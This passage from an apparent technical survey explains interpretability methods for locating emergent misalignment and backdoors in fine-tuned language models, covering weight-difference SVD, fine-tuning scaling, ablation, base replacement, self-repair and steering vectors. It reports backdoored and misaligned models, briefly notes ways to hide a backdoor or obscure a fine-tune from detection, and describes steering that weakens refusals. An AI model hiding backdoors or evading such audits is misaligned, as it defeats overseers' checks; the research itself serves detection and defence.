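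The 2026 paper also measures how much each solution affects predictions on pre-training text for a given size of change. The general solution has the greater effect, which the researchers take as a sign that the model already represents misalignment as an important concept. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* gives the broader claim some independent support. It tried different learning schedules and found no strong run that combined better broad alignment with an equal or lower training loss. But these explanations were made after the fact, and Soligo concedes that the measures lack a strong theoretical basis, that the team has not tested whether they predict how a new model will generalise, and that it ran no pre-training experiments.

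### Decomposing a larger change

Most fine-tuned models have changes of much higher rank, and full fine-tuning places no limit on rank. In these cases, the columns of B can't be read one by one, because multiplying B by an invertible matrix and A by its inverse can change every column without changing ΔW. Methods that learn from adapter weights have to allow for these equivalent factorizations, including those in *W2T* (2026), which predict an adapter's training data or test scores from its weights alone.

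Singular value decomposition (SVD) avoids the problem by working on ΔW itself. It writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one terms:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term works like a rank-one adapter: vᵢ is the input pattern that activates it, uᵢ is the direction it adds, and the singular value σᵢ is its gain. The u and v vectors have length one, and the terms run from the largest gain to the smallest.

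In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) took the 20 leading u vectors from each of the two writing matrices in every layer. They ran harmless text through the fine-tuned model, recorded the range of alignment between its activations and each vector, and flagged any input whose alignment fell outside that range. On models with backdoors that switch off refusals, this method flagged 93% to 100% of the prompts with a trigger and fewer than 1% of harmless ones. On models trained to forget a subject, it flagged 36% to 95% of the questions about that subject. They also applied the vectors to widely used chat models and found that developers had trained for emoji and for writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney.

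A direction's effect on behaviour depends on more than its singular value. Each term adds σᵢ × (vᵢ · x) × uᵢ, so a singular value of 3 contributes only 0.3 if vᵢ · x is 0.1, while a singular value of 1 contributes 2 if vᵢ · x is 2. Even a large contribution has little effect if later layers make little use of it. In Zhong and Raghunathan's case study of one backdoored model, the direction that cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from those without it ranked twelfth in its matrix, so an analyst who checked only the first few would have missed it.

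The u vectors can also be decoded into words. Petrowitsch and colleagues did this with the J++ lens for five kinds of backdoor, one of them trained in two ways, each with and without the penalty that hides a backdoor from activation differences. In 11 of the 12 cases, a word that identified the behaviour was among the top ten tokens. But the method misses a fine-tune that changes only the matrices that read from the residual stream, because those matrices' u vectors don't lie in the stream. Someone can also obscure a fine-tune by reordering the hidden units of an MLP, which makes ΔW large in every direction without changing the model's function.

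For each backdoor, they also trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One method searched the reading matrices for the trigger and often ranked it first or second, but it ranked the trigger just as high in the control model. Both models had learned to read the trigger, so a high ranking is not evidence of a backdoor. Refusal words in the readout for one of the backdoors were also a false finding.

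A different control tests whether the arrangement of the entries in a weight change matters. *Writing Weights or Training Them?* shuffled the entries within each matrix of a hand-designed change that had improved spatial reasoning, and accuracy returned to the base model's level. Shuffling keeps the overall size of a change but usually destroys its low rank, so a closer control for an adapter would keep the singular values and replace the u and v vectors with random ones.

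All of this requires the base weights. Zhong and Raghunathan also tried decomposing the fine-tuned matrices directly, with results from perfect detection to near chance, depending on the model. The type of fine-tuning may be part of the reason. According to *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024), LoRA adds new directions that rank among the ten strongest in a fine-tuned matrix and resemble none of the base model's, while full fine-tuning does not. A change made by LoRA might therefore be noticeable without the base model, but an analyst would still have to guess which directions were new.

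### Turning fine-tuning up and down

Another approach leaves the change in one piece and varies its strength. Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, split what each layer adds to the residual stream into two parts:

base part = what the base model's layer would add, given the same input

fine-tuning part = what the fine-tuned layer adds − base part

Both parts use the fine-tuned model's current activations as input, so their sum is exactly what the fine-tuned layer adds. The researchers ran the model with the fine-tuning part multiplied by a factor α. Setting α to 1 gives the fine-tuned model, and setting it to 0 gives the base model. In Llama 2 13B, raising α to 1.25 increased agreement with Christian beliefs by 24%. The researchers also tested nine models on 23 attitudes and traits, choosing α between 0.75 and 1.25 for each one. Choosing α to raise agreement increased the average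 by 1.6% to 5.2% on questions not used to choose α, and choosing it to lower agreement reduced the average by 2.8% to 25.2%.

Scaling can also expose a tendency that ordinary tests miss. When Soligo and colleagues trained narrow medical models with too weak a KL penalty, some gave misaligned answers to general questions only after the team scaled up the trained parameters. These models had learned the broad tendency, but the penalty had kept it too weak to show. Models trained with a stronger penalty passed this test. The test takes little more work than an ordinary evaluation and doesn't require the analyst to know which direction to look for.

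Nuti and colleagues also define a score for how much fine-tuning contributes to a particular response. They add up each part over all layers at the last token and compare their sizes:

TuCo = size of fine-tuning sum ÷ (size of base sum + size of fine-tuning sum)

The size of a vector here is the sum of its entries, ignoring minus signs. If the base parts add up to (6, −2) and the fine-tuning parts to (1, 1), TuCo is 2 ÷ (8 + 2) = 0.2. Jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, generally lowered TuCo. When a random prompt that got a harmful answer from Llama 2 13B was paired with a random one that failed to, the successful prompt had the lower TuCo 87% of the time.

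The score measures only the size of the contribution. It might be high because fine-tuning changed the model's formatting, and contributions from different layers can cancel out in the sum. Nuti and colleagues tested the score on chat models and their safety training. In an emergently misaligned model, a high score on a harmful answer would show that fine-tuning was active there, but not that it caused the harm.

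### Training a model to describe its own change

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained models to describe a weight change in words. They made 4,760 rank-one adapters for the same base model. Each adapter made the model bring up a particular topic, such as basketball, when a prompt began with a secret code. They then trained one more adapter that could be added on top of any of these. With both adapters applied, the model had to answer the question "What topic were you trained on?"

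On 100 adapters not seen in training, the Qwen3-4B version scored an average of 4.76 out of 5 for naming the right topic. Asking the fine-tuned model directly scored 1.21, and asking it 20 varied questions scored 1.38. The method also worked on higher-rank adapters and on full fine-tuning, though less well on the latter for Qwen3-4B. Unlike methods that depend on observing the behaviour, it did not need a prompt that triggers it.

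The method failed when the kind of change differed from the one it was trained on. A version trained to name hidden topics scored 1.25 on models fine-tuned on news stories, where the task was to give the headline, and a version trained on news scored 1.22 on hidden topics. Another version, trained to report the secret codes, got none of 100 right in any of the five models tested. Goel and colleagues hope that larger and more varied training sets will help. For now, an analyst who wanted a description of emergent misalignment would probably first have to fine-tune many models with known forms of it, all from the same base model. The analyst would also need to check the description against the model's behaviour, because a fluent answer can be wrong.

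## Removing or replacing a part of the model

The methods described so far produce candidates, such as a direction, a feature or a piece of the weight change. To test whether the fine-tuned model depends on a candidate, an analyst removes it and checks whether the behaviour disappears. The later layers still read some value from the residual stream after the removal, so the analyst has to choose what to put in the candidate's place.

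### Four values to choose from

Take the activation (3, 1) and the direction (0.6, 0.8). The activation's component along the direction is the dot product, 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6. An analyst can set this component to any value c and leave the rest of the activation alone:

new activation = (3, 1) + (c − 2.6) × (0.6, 0.8)

Suppose that in the fine-tuned model, the component's value averages 2.0 over a set of texts and is 3.1 on another prompt. In the base model, its value on that prompt is 1.5.

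| Replacement | c | New activation | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | (1.44, −1.08) | 2.6 |
| Average | 2.0 | (2.64, 0.52) | 0.6 |
| Another prompt's value | 3.1 | (3.30, 1.40) | 0.5 |
| Base model's value | 1.5 | (2.34, 0.12) | 1.1 |

Different ways of removing or replacing a component are different experiments. Setting a component to zero is not necessarily a clean removal, because zero has no special meaning to the model. If the component's value normally lies between 1 and 4, the later layers never received a zero from it in training. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) warns that such an unusual value can itself act as a strong signal.

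Replacing an activation with an average, or with its value on another prompt (called resampling), keeps it closer to its usual range. But as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out, both methods remove only the information that varies across texts and keep whatever is constant. This is a serious drawback for fine-tuned models. Minder and colleagues found that narrow fine-tuning adds much the same shift on every text, and an average taken from the fine-tuned model includes that shift. A model's readiness to give bad advice on any subject could therefore survive this kind of ablation.

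With a well-chosen second prompt, an analyst can change one thing and hold the rest fixed. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) gives the example of a prompt about where the Colosseum is. Patching in activations from an Italian version of the prompt shows where the model stores the language, and patching in activations from a prompt about the Louvre shows where it handles the landmark. A question that draws misaligned answers has no matching second prompt, so the replacement activations have to come from the base model. Patching in the base model's value for a component shows what would happen if fine-tuning had not changed that component on this text.

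Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, measure how much the choice of replacement matters. A replacement deletes information that the model needed, and they point out that it can also "spoof" the later layers by inserting false or contradictory information. To reduce the spoofing, they search for the constant value that harms the model's predictions least. Zero and the average contain no more information about the prompt than this constant does, so any extra harm they cause must come from spoofing.

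They tested this on GPT-2 small with the sentences about Mary and John. For the median attention head or MLP, substituting the best constant did only 11.1% as much harm as substituting zero, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as substituting the average. Most of a typical component's apparent importance under zeroing therefore came from the choice of zero as the replacement.

Removing even a single direction can greatly change a model's behavior. Many chat models, for example, rely largely on one direction to refuse harmful requests.

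### Base replacement

Base replacement needs both models in memory at once:

1. Give both models the same tokens.
2. Record what the chosen part outputs in the base model at each token.
3. Run the fine-tuned model, overwriting the part's output with the recorded one, and let the later layers carry on from there.
4. Sample the next token, add it to the text that both models read, and repeat.

The part can be a direction, an attention head or a whole layer. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) swaps one layer at a time, in either direction, between a base model and a version trained on human preferences. The score for each swap is the log-probability of a preferred answer minus that of a rejected one.

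Putting a part's fine-tuned values into the base model tests whether that part is sufficient. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), swapping in these values along 16 directions at one layer gave the base model about 91–94% of the fine-tuned model's performance.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, replaced the activations at a whole layer of a misaligned model. They had fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on bad financial advice while penalising changes to 20 features in layer 20 that can cause misalignment. The penalty worked at first, but misalignment returned with longer training, and one of the resulting models gave misaligned answers about 32% of the time. They overwrote this model's residual stream at layer 20 with the base model's at every generated token. Misaligned answers fell to 0%, no answers were incoherent, and 2% were refusals.

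The replacement discards everything that fine-tuning changed in the first 20 layers at those tokens, so its complete success is less surprising than it looks. It is more informative that the other 12 layers did not bring the misalignment back, even though they kept their fine-tuned weights and still had access to fine-tuned activations at the prompt's tokens. A separate experiment supports this, because misalignment returned even when Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze those 12 layers during training. The search can therefore concentrate on the first 20 layers, although these experiments do not identify the heads or MLPs responsible. The test used only general questions, so the replacement might also have stopped the bad financial advice.

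Replacing a component's activation with the base model's also removes the effects of changes in earlier layers. A head's output depends on both its weights and its input, so a head with unchanged weights can still matter if it passes on something fine-tuning altered earlier. *Weight Patching* (2026) therefore treats swapped activations as evidence of where information takes effect, which may not be where training put it. Swapping the weights is a better test of where training put the information.

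### Attention heads in three misaligned models

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* applies base replacement to individual heads. Its medical, finance and sports models all started from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and the researchers looked for heads that all three relied on.

They ranked the heads by how far each one pushed the activations towards a misalignment direction. Like Soligo and colleagues, they found this direction by subtracting the average activations on good answers from the average on bad ones. They used 50 pairs of good and bad answers to the same questions. Because the good and bad answers also differ in content and style, the direction may partly reflect those differences.

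They chose layer 23 of 36, where the fine-tuned models' activations leaned clearly more towards the direction than the base model's. As a check, they added the direction at that layer, which raised the number of misaligned answers in all three models. In the sports model, for example, the number rose from 30 to 48 out of 80.

For each of the 368 heads in earlier layers, they then ran the base model with that one head's output taken from the fine-tuned model:

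push = cosine similarity to the direction with the head inserted − cosine similarity without it

Three heads ranked in the top five for all three models: heads 1 and 4 in layer 21 and head 3 in layer 18, counting from zero. If each top five were drawn at random from the 368 heads, the chance of all three lists sharing any head would be less than one in a thousand. But the models started from the same weights, so these heads might rank highly after any fine-tuning. Ranking the heads of a model trained on harmless data would help show whether they do.

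The main test replaced all five top heads in each model with the base model's versions while the model wrote its answers. Matched random sets of heads served as controls.

| Model | Misaligned, unchanged | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced (average of ten sets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Finance | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

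In the finance and sports models, random replacements did not lower the rate on average, so the large drops are unlikely to come from disturbance alone. The medical result is weaker, possibly because the five heads account for less of that model's shift towards its misalignment direction. In the ranking stage, inserting all five heads together into the base model reproduced about 48% of the finance model's shift at layer 23 and 52% of the sports model's, but only 22% of the medical model's. More of the medical model's shift must come from other heads or from the MLPs.

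The researchers also tested whether the three shared heads do similar work in each model. They took the heads' outputs from one misaligned model, the donor, and inserted them into another, the target. Their score was the margin, the preference for a fixed bad answer over a fixed good one:

recovery = (margin with donor heads − margin with base heads) ÷ (target's own margin − margin with base heads)

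The finance model had an average margin of 0.013, which fell to −0.107 with the base model's heads. With the medical model's heads it was −0.037, so the medical heads restored 0.070 of the lost 0.120, or 58%. The researchers instead calculated this ratio for each prompt and then averaged the results, which gives 0.59. Across all six pairings, the averages ranged from 0.59 to 1.19, where 1 means the donor's heads work as well as the target's own.

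This is fairly good evidence that the heads are partly interchangeable, and it complements the earlier finding that a misalignment direction from one model works in another. However, recovery varied widely around the averages, from 0.02 to 2.73 on single prompts. On one of the nine prompts, replacing the shared heads with the base model's increased the preference for the bad answer in all three models instead of reducing it.

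All these tests used the same nine prompts. The fixed answers all came from the medical model. This may bias the ranking as well as the margin, because the researchers also took the misalignment directions from that model's answers.

These results locate parts of the model but do not describe a circuit, despite the question in the paper's title. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues could say that a Name Mover Head attends to "Mary" and copies that name. There is no comparable account of which tokens the three shared heads attend to, what they copy or which later parts use it. The researchers who studied the shared heads say their intervention does not establish that the set is complete or minimal. The heads may only carry a signal that MLPs in earlier layers compute. Without the heads, at least 11% of answers in every model were still misaligned.

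### When the rest of the model compensates

Some of the remaining misalignment could come from other parts of the model that matter more once the five heads are gone. This effect, called self-repair, can make an important part look unimportant when it is removed. It appeared in GPT-2 small as the Backup Name Mover Heads.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how later layers respond when a layer's output is replaced, using a 7-billion-parameter model completing factual statements. They compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the answer's logit, with everything after it held fixed. The total effect is how far the logit falls when they replace the layer's output and let later layers respond. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, though it should be larger if the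 removal also disrupts later layers.

McGrath and colleagues found that after they replaced one attention layer's output, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer. The late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the most likely token, also lowered it less. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the model, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Wang and colleagues had suggested that backup heads might result from dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. McGrath and colleagues' model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation.

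Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for single heads on ordinary text:

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, and the logit falls by only 0.2 when the head is removed, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair was found in many later heads across several model families, but its size varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

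Part of self-repair is a side effect of normalisation. Before computing logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. A head whose output points in a similar direction to the rest of the stream makes the stream longer, so removing the head shortens it, and every other contribution is then larger after the division. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and the removal scales everything else up by 2%. The logit changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31 instead of −0.5, even though no other component's output has changed. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of self-repair to this effect, and they stress that the figure is rough.

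Another part comes from neurons that partly cancel what earlier components write. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, the net contribution is 0.3. Removing the head also removes the neuron's subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. This small drop can look like repair even though no other component has taken over the head's work.

If removing a head changes little, an analyst should try removing it together with other candidates before dismissing it. The published measurements cover the logit of one next token, so they are a poor guide to how much other parts of the model will compensate over several paragraphs of bad advice.

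### An ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that this kind of cancellation explains self-repair in general. Rushing and Nanda had thought a single explanation unlikely. Ahmad and colleagues say researchers missed the pattern because an ablation pushes a part by an amount that nobody chose or measured.

They asked four chat models whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed in one detail. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly over half of the effect on the verdict. If such a neuron has the value a on a statement and a′ on its partner, the midpoint is m = (a + a′) ÷ 2 and the contrast is Δ = a′ − a. Replacing the neuron's value with v then gives a dose:

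λ = 2 × (m − v) ÷ Δ

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron as it was. At 0, the neuron sits at the midpoint and no longer distinguishes the two statements, and at −1 it takes the partner's value. Anything outside the range from −1 to +1 pushes it beyond both of its normal values. The table compares two invented pairs, using 4.4 as the dataset average:

| Replacement value | Dose if a = 5 and a′ = 3 | Dose if a = 4.1 and a′ = 3.9 |
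|---|---|---|
| Average (4.4) | +0.4 | +4 |
| Partner's value | −1 | −1 |
| Zero | −4 | −40 |

Mean ablation is a mild intervention for the first pair and an extreme one for the second, because the formula divides by the contrast. In Ahmad and colleagues' data, it produced doses as large as 5.1. Resampling was no better controlled, since a value from a statement of the same kind changed almost nothing, while a value from the opposite kind acted as a full swap.

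The next step was to vary the dose deliberately and measure how much a later part contributed to the verdict. Within the normal range, the contribution roughly followed a straight line:

contribution = own contribution + γ × λ

The slope γ describes how the later part responds to the neuron. If γ is negative, the part is a "counterweight". For example, a counterweight that contributes 0 on its own and has a slope of −0.5 lowers the verdict's score by 0.5 in the normal model, leaves it unchanged at a dose of 0, and raises it by 0.5 at a dose of −1. On this account, the part already responds to the neuron in the normal model, and ablation changes what it responds to. Comparing only the normal and ablated models would suggest instead that a backup had switched on.

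Counterweights also respond at moderate doses, so apparent self-repair does not require an abnormal activation. Out-of-range doses are a separate problem because the response levels off beyond a dose of −1 and is no longer linear, which makes the result of a large accidental dose difficult to interpret.

Of 81 later parts in the four models, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the contributions fairly well at two doses in between. In GPT-2 small, five of the seven Backup Name Mover Heads that the researchers could test were counterweights, which casts doubt on the idea that these heads stay inactive until needed.

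The case for a single explanation is still incomplete. The researchers tested the four chat models on only one task, which had a one-word answer, and chose parts connected to words for truth and falsehood. They acknowledge that other parts may really switch on only after an ablation. They also attribute at most 4.5% of the effect they audited to normalisation, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate. The difference may come from the intervention, since deleting a head reduces the norm of the residual stream, while swapping in a partner's value may not.

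Ahmad and colleagues did not test fine-tuned models, but their formula also helps in choosing between replacements there if the base model's value is used as the partner's. In the earlier example, where the component's value is 2.6 and its base value is 1.5, m is 2.05 and Δ is −1.1. Setting the component to zero is then a dose of −3.7, while replacing it with the average of 2.0 is a dose of −0.1. Replacing it with the base value is a dose of −1 for every prompt. This can still release counterweights, but the size of the dose is known. Moving the component only part of the way to the base value would show whether the behaviour weakens gradually or disappears suddenly.

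### When the damage is general

An ablation can also make a part look more important than it is. A bad replacement value can disrupt later layers unrelated to the behaviour under study, and a model that no longer works properly may stop giving misaligned advice. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports a related problem with zeroing, which required keeping more components than mean ablation did to maintain good performance.

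An ablation that turns bad advice into nonsense lowers the misaligned rate, because incoherent answers don't count as misaligned. Reporting coherence as well shows whether this has happened. In the finance model, replacing the five heads raised the number of coherent answers from 118 to 132 out of 144. The misaligned share of coherent answers fell from 62% to 14%, so incoherence can't explain the drop.

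Tests of unrelated abilities can reveal subtler damage if they are sensitive enough. The study of the shared heads included 30 multiple-choice mathematics questions, 20 of which had "C" as the right answer. Base replacement changed each model's score by at most one question. However, the finance model scored 20 before the replacement and 21 after it, about what it would get by always answering "C", so the test may have been too insensitive to detect damage to that model.

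Repeating an ablation with a different replacement value also helps, because a part that matters only when set to zero is suspect. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) found that changing the method or the score can change which parts appear important. The shared-heads result passed a small test of this kind. Setting the top five heads to zero lowered the margin by 0.066, 0.148 and 0.110 in the medical, finance and sports models, compared with 0.017 or less for one random set of heads in each model.

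Base replacement disrupts the model less than zeroing, but it can still cause damage, as it did in Gemma 3 1B, because it puts a value from one model among activations from another. A matched random control shows how large this effect is. Rushing and Nanda also suggest avoiding zero ablation, which changes the length of the residual stream most, and holding the normalisation factor at its original value during the intervention. If holding the factor constant restores the behaviour, the change of scale caused it to disappear.

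## Adding a steering vector

An analyst can test whether a direction is sufficient for the behaviour by adding it to the activations of a model that behaves well, usually the base model. The weights stay the same, so the model returns to normal when the analyst stops adding the vector. Ablation and base replacement test instead whether a part of the fine-tuned model is necessary for the behaviour.

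### The procedure

Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, describe steering in three steps: choose a concept, compute a vector for it, and add the vector at certain layers while the model generates text. To use steering as evidence about fine-tuning, an analyst also has to vary the strength and check the quality of the text:

1. Build the vector v by subtracting one average activation from another at the same layer.
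2. Choose the layers and tokens at which to add it.
3. Replace each activation h at those places with h + α × v, and repeat this for several values of the strength α.
4. Score the answers for the behaviour and for coherence at every strength.
5. Repeat the sweep with control vectors of the same length.

The value of α means little by itself, because the size of the push is α times the length of v. At α = 3, a vector of length 5 moves an activation by 15, which is modest if the activation has length 100 and overwhelming if it has length 10. It is therefore best to report the push as a share of the typical activation length at that layer.

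There are three common ways to build the vector, and each picks up more than the intended concept:

| Subtraction | What else the vector contains |
|---|---|
| Prompts that ask for a trait minus prompts that ask for its opposite | The wording and length of the prompts, and the effect of following an instruction |
| Bad answers minus good answers to the same questions | Differences in style, length and subject |
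| Fine-tuned model minus base model on identical text | Everything else that fine-tuning changed, such as the subject and format of the data |

This extra content can produce an effect by itself. If every bad answer used to build the vector is "Yes", the vector may only make "Yes" more likely, which would look like a change of character on yes-or-no questions. Using "Yes" and "No" equally often as the bad answer removes this problem. More generally, an analyst can build a second vector in a different way and check whether it has the same effect.

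*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) compared seven kinds of prompt for building vectors. The prompts differed in whether they included an instruction, worked examples or a ready-made answer. For the same behaviour, the vectors pointed in clearly different directions but worked about equally well overall. Braun also checked how much data a vector needs. For most of the 36 behaviours, a vector built from 150 pairs of answers had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one built from 500 pairs.

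### Adding a fine-tuning difference to the base model

Minder and colleagues added their activation differences only to the fine-tuned model. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test by adding such a difference to the base model. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on 6,000 examples of insecure code, then ran only the requests from those examples through both models. They averaged the activation difference over each request's tokens, then over all requests. They added the resulting vectors to the base model at layers 22 to 25 of 64, with α = 3, while it read a prompt and wrote the first three tokens of its answer.

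They tested the steered model on 313 harmful requests from a benchmark called StrongREJECT. An answer counted as misaligned if it complied to any degree and scored above 50 for coherence. They repeated the experiment with five other models, three of which appear here:

| Model | Base | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Base with vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0% | 19.8% | 23.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 1.6% | 21.7% | 57.5% |
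| Gemma 3 12B | 2.9% | 1.9% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2% | 0.6% | 20.5% |

A vector from narrow training can therefore have broad effects. The steered models' harmful answers also contained less irrelevant code than those from the fine-tuned models, so the vector did not carry over all of the narrow content. In Gemma and Llama, the vector had a large effect even though fine-tuning had not raised the rate on this benchmark. Steering may have amplified a tendency too weak to show, as scaling up the trained parameters did for some of Soligo and colleagues' narrow medical models.

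Cao and colleagues conclude that steering can be more dangerous than the fine-tuning it is derived from, but the two are hard to compare at this strength. The difference at each layer already includes the shift carried over from earlier layers, so steering at consecutive layers adds the same shift several times. If the vectors for the four layers are similar, adding each at α = 3 shifts the residual stream by about twelve times the average shift that fine-tuning caused.

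The researchers also varied the strength, this time adding vectors at layers 0 to 15 of Qwen3.5-27B. The misaligned rate was 0.3% at α = 1, 8.6% at α = 2 and 37.4% at α = 2.5, then fell to 12.8% at α = 3 and zero at α = 5. It fell because most answers became incoherent. At α = 3, only 63 of the 313 answers were coherent, and 40 of those were harmful. At α = 5, only four were coherent, and much of the output was stray formatting markers.

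At α = 1, steering shifts each layer by as much as fine-tuning did, yet the steered model gave only one harmful answer, while the fine-tuned model gave 62. At these layers, the average difference is enough to cause misalignment only when it is scaled up. Fine-tuning may work partly through changes that depend on the text, which averaging removes, or through changes that appear only while the model writes its answer.

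The choice of layers also had a large effect. At α = 3, the rate was 14.4% for layers 21 to 24 and 33.6% for layers 22 to 25. But the main comparison gave 23.3% for layers 22 to 25 at the same α, so a ten-point gap between two settings may not mean much.

As a control, Cao and colleagues built a vector in the same way from a model fine-tuned on secure code. Adding this vector produced no harmful answers, and almost all the answers were coherent. This suggests that the insecure content matters, although they did not rescale the two vectors to the same length. A random vector of equal length would also be a useful control, because a 2025 study by Korznikov and colleagues, which the paper cites, found that even random vectors can weaken refusals. The secure-code model itself complied with 9.9% of the requests, so a vector can also fail to reproduce a change that fine-tuning caused.

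All these figures measure compliance with harmful requests, so a vector that only weakened refusals would also score highly, even if it didn't cause bad answers to harmless questions.

### Persona vectors

A persona vector is a steering vector for a character trait. Chen, Arditi and colleagues developed the method in *Persona Vectors* (2025). According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), they prompted a model to show a trait and then to suppress it, and subtracted one set of activations from the other. Adding a persona vector for a harmful trait induced misalignment, and subtracting the vector reduced it. The vectors also predicted the personality changes from narrow fine-tuning.

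One way to make such a prediction is to measure how far fine-tuning moved the average activation along the persona vector:

shift = (average fine-tuned activation − average base activation) · v

A model whose activations shift further along a trait's persona vector should show more of that trait. Unlike steering, measuring this shift captures a change that fine-tuning itself made, at its actual size. However, a fine-tune that changes activations a lot overall will probably score highly on many traits, so the analyst should also measure the shift for unrelated traits.

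*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) examined when these directions form and found that vectors taken from early in pre-training could still steer the finished chat model. The study concludes that later training mostly adjusts how strongly a model expresses personas it already has, and that most of the suppression happens during preference training. This fits OpenAI's account of the toxic persona in GPT-4o. But successful steering shows only that the finished model responds to the early vector, and it might respond just as well to a different one.

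### Different vectors with the same effect

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that steering can't reveal which direction a model uses to represent a concept. Their argument has four steps:

1. For a small push, the later layers respond roughly in proportion. The change in the logits is α × Jv, where the matrix J describes how each logit responds to a small change at the steered layer.
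2. Some direction v₀ has no effect on the logits, so Jv₀ = 0.
3. Then J(v + v₀) = Jv. Adding any multiple of v₀ to v leaves the effect unchanged, so infinitely many vectors do the same thing.
4. An analyst who sees only the outputs therefore can't tell which of these vectors the model itself uses.

Suppose there is a single output and J = (1, 1, 0), so adding a vector changes the output by the sum of the vector's first two entries. The vectors (2, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0) and (1, 1, 5) then all raise the output by 2. The first two are perpendicular, and most of the length of (1, 1, 5) comes from its third entry, which doesn't affect the output.

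The argument depends on there being a direction with no effect on any logit. In a real model, J has a row for each of tens of thousands of logits, and it changes with the prompt. Two more prompts, each again with a single output, are enough to tell the three vectors apart:

| Vector | Prompt with J = (1, 1, 0) | Prompt with J = (1, 0, 0) | Prompt with J = (0, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
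| (0, 2, 0) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1, 5) | 2 | 1 | 5 |

No two different vectors can agree on all three prompts. An invisible direction must have no effect on any logit for any prompt, and the proof assumes that one exists without showing it. Venkatesh and Kurapath accept that J could in principle respond to every direction. They argue that in practice it responds appreciably to only a few, because the activations of Llama 3.1 8B on 200 prompts varied substantially in only about 60 of 4,096 dimensions. But the directions in which activations vary may not be the ones the logits are sensitive to, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not check this. If they used one activation per prompt, 200 prompts could not have spanned more than 200 dimensions anyway.

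Their experiments also support a weaker claim than the title suggests. They built vectors for five traits, such as politeness, in two models, added a random perpendicular vector of length one, and found that the trait scores hardly changed. But a vector of length one may be tiny compared with the steering vector. When they added a perpendicular vector as long as the steering vector, the Qwen model's logits changed about as much as they had under steering. For politeness, the changes were 52.95 and 53.14.

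The researchers point out that replacing the steering vector with a random one of equal length changed the logits more than adding the perpendicular vector did. For Qwen, adding the perpendicular vector had 0.67 to 0.73 times the effect of the replacement. However, the replacement also removes the original vector, so it moves the activation √2 times as far. If the logits were equally sensitive to every direction, the ratio would be 1 ÷ √2 ≈ 0.71, so the Qwen result is not evidence of invisible directions. The ratios for Llama were lower, between 0.47 and 0.68, which suggests that the perpendicular directions matter somewhat less in that model.

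They also compared each vector with a second one, the direction in which the activations varied most. For sentiment in Llama, the two had a cosine similarity of −0.54 but led to similar sentiment scores. A test like this needs an unsteered baseline for each vector, because two vectors that do nothing would also produce similar scores.

Most steering experiments still face this problem, because analysts usually reduce thousands of outputs to one number, such as the misaligned rate, which brings back the case where J has a single row. The vectors from Braun's seven kinds of prompt differed but had similar effects, as did Wang and colleagues' retrained vectors. Scoring several behaviours on varied prompts narrows the set of equivalent vectors. Recording activations at later layers also helps, since a vector that leaves the logits unchanged may still change activations in those layers. Larger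 steering strengths can also separate vectors, because the later layers then no longer respond in proportion.

None of this would show that a model uses a direction when nobody is steering it. To show that, the analyst needs to know whether the model's own activations move along the direction when the behaviour occurs. The shift along a persona vector measures this movement.

### Why some behaviours are hard to steer

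Steering can also fail to produce a behaviour the model is capable of. Braun studied this in Llama 2 7B Chat with 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about a model's personality and behaviour. For each set, he took the activation at the answer that matched the behaviour, subtracted the activation at the other answer, and averaged the differences over 250 questions to get a steering vector. He then tested the vector on 500 other questions by measuring how it changed the logit of the matching answer relative to the other one. The vectors worked well on some sets, but on others they moved many answers in the wrong direction.

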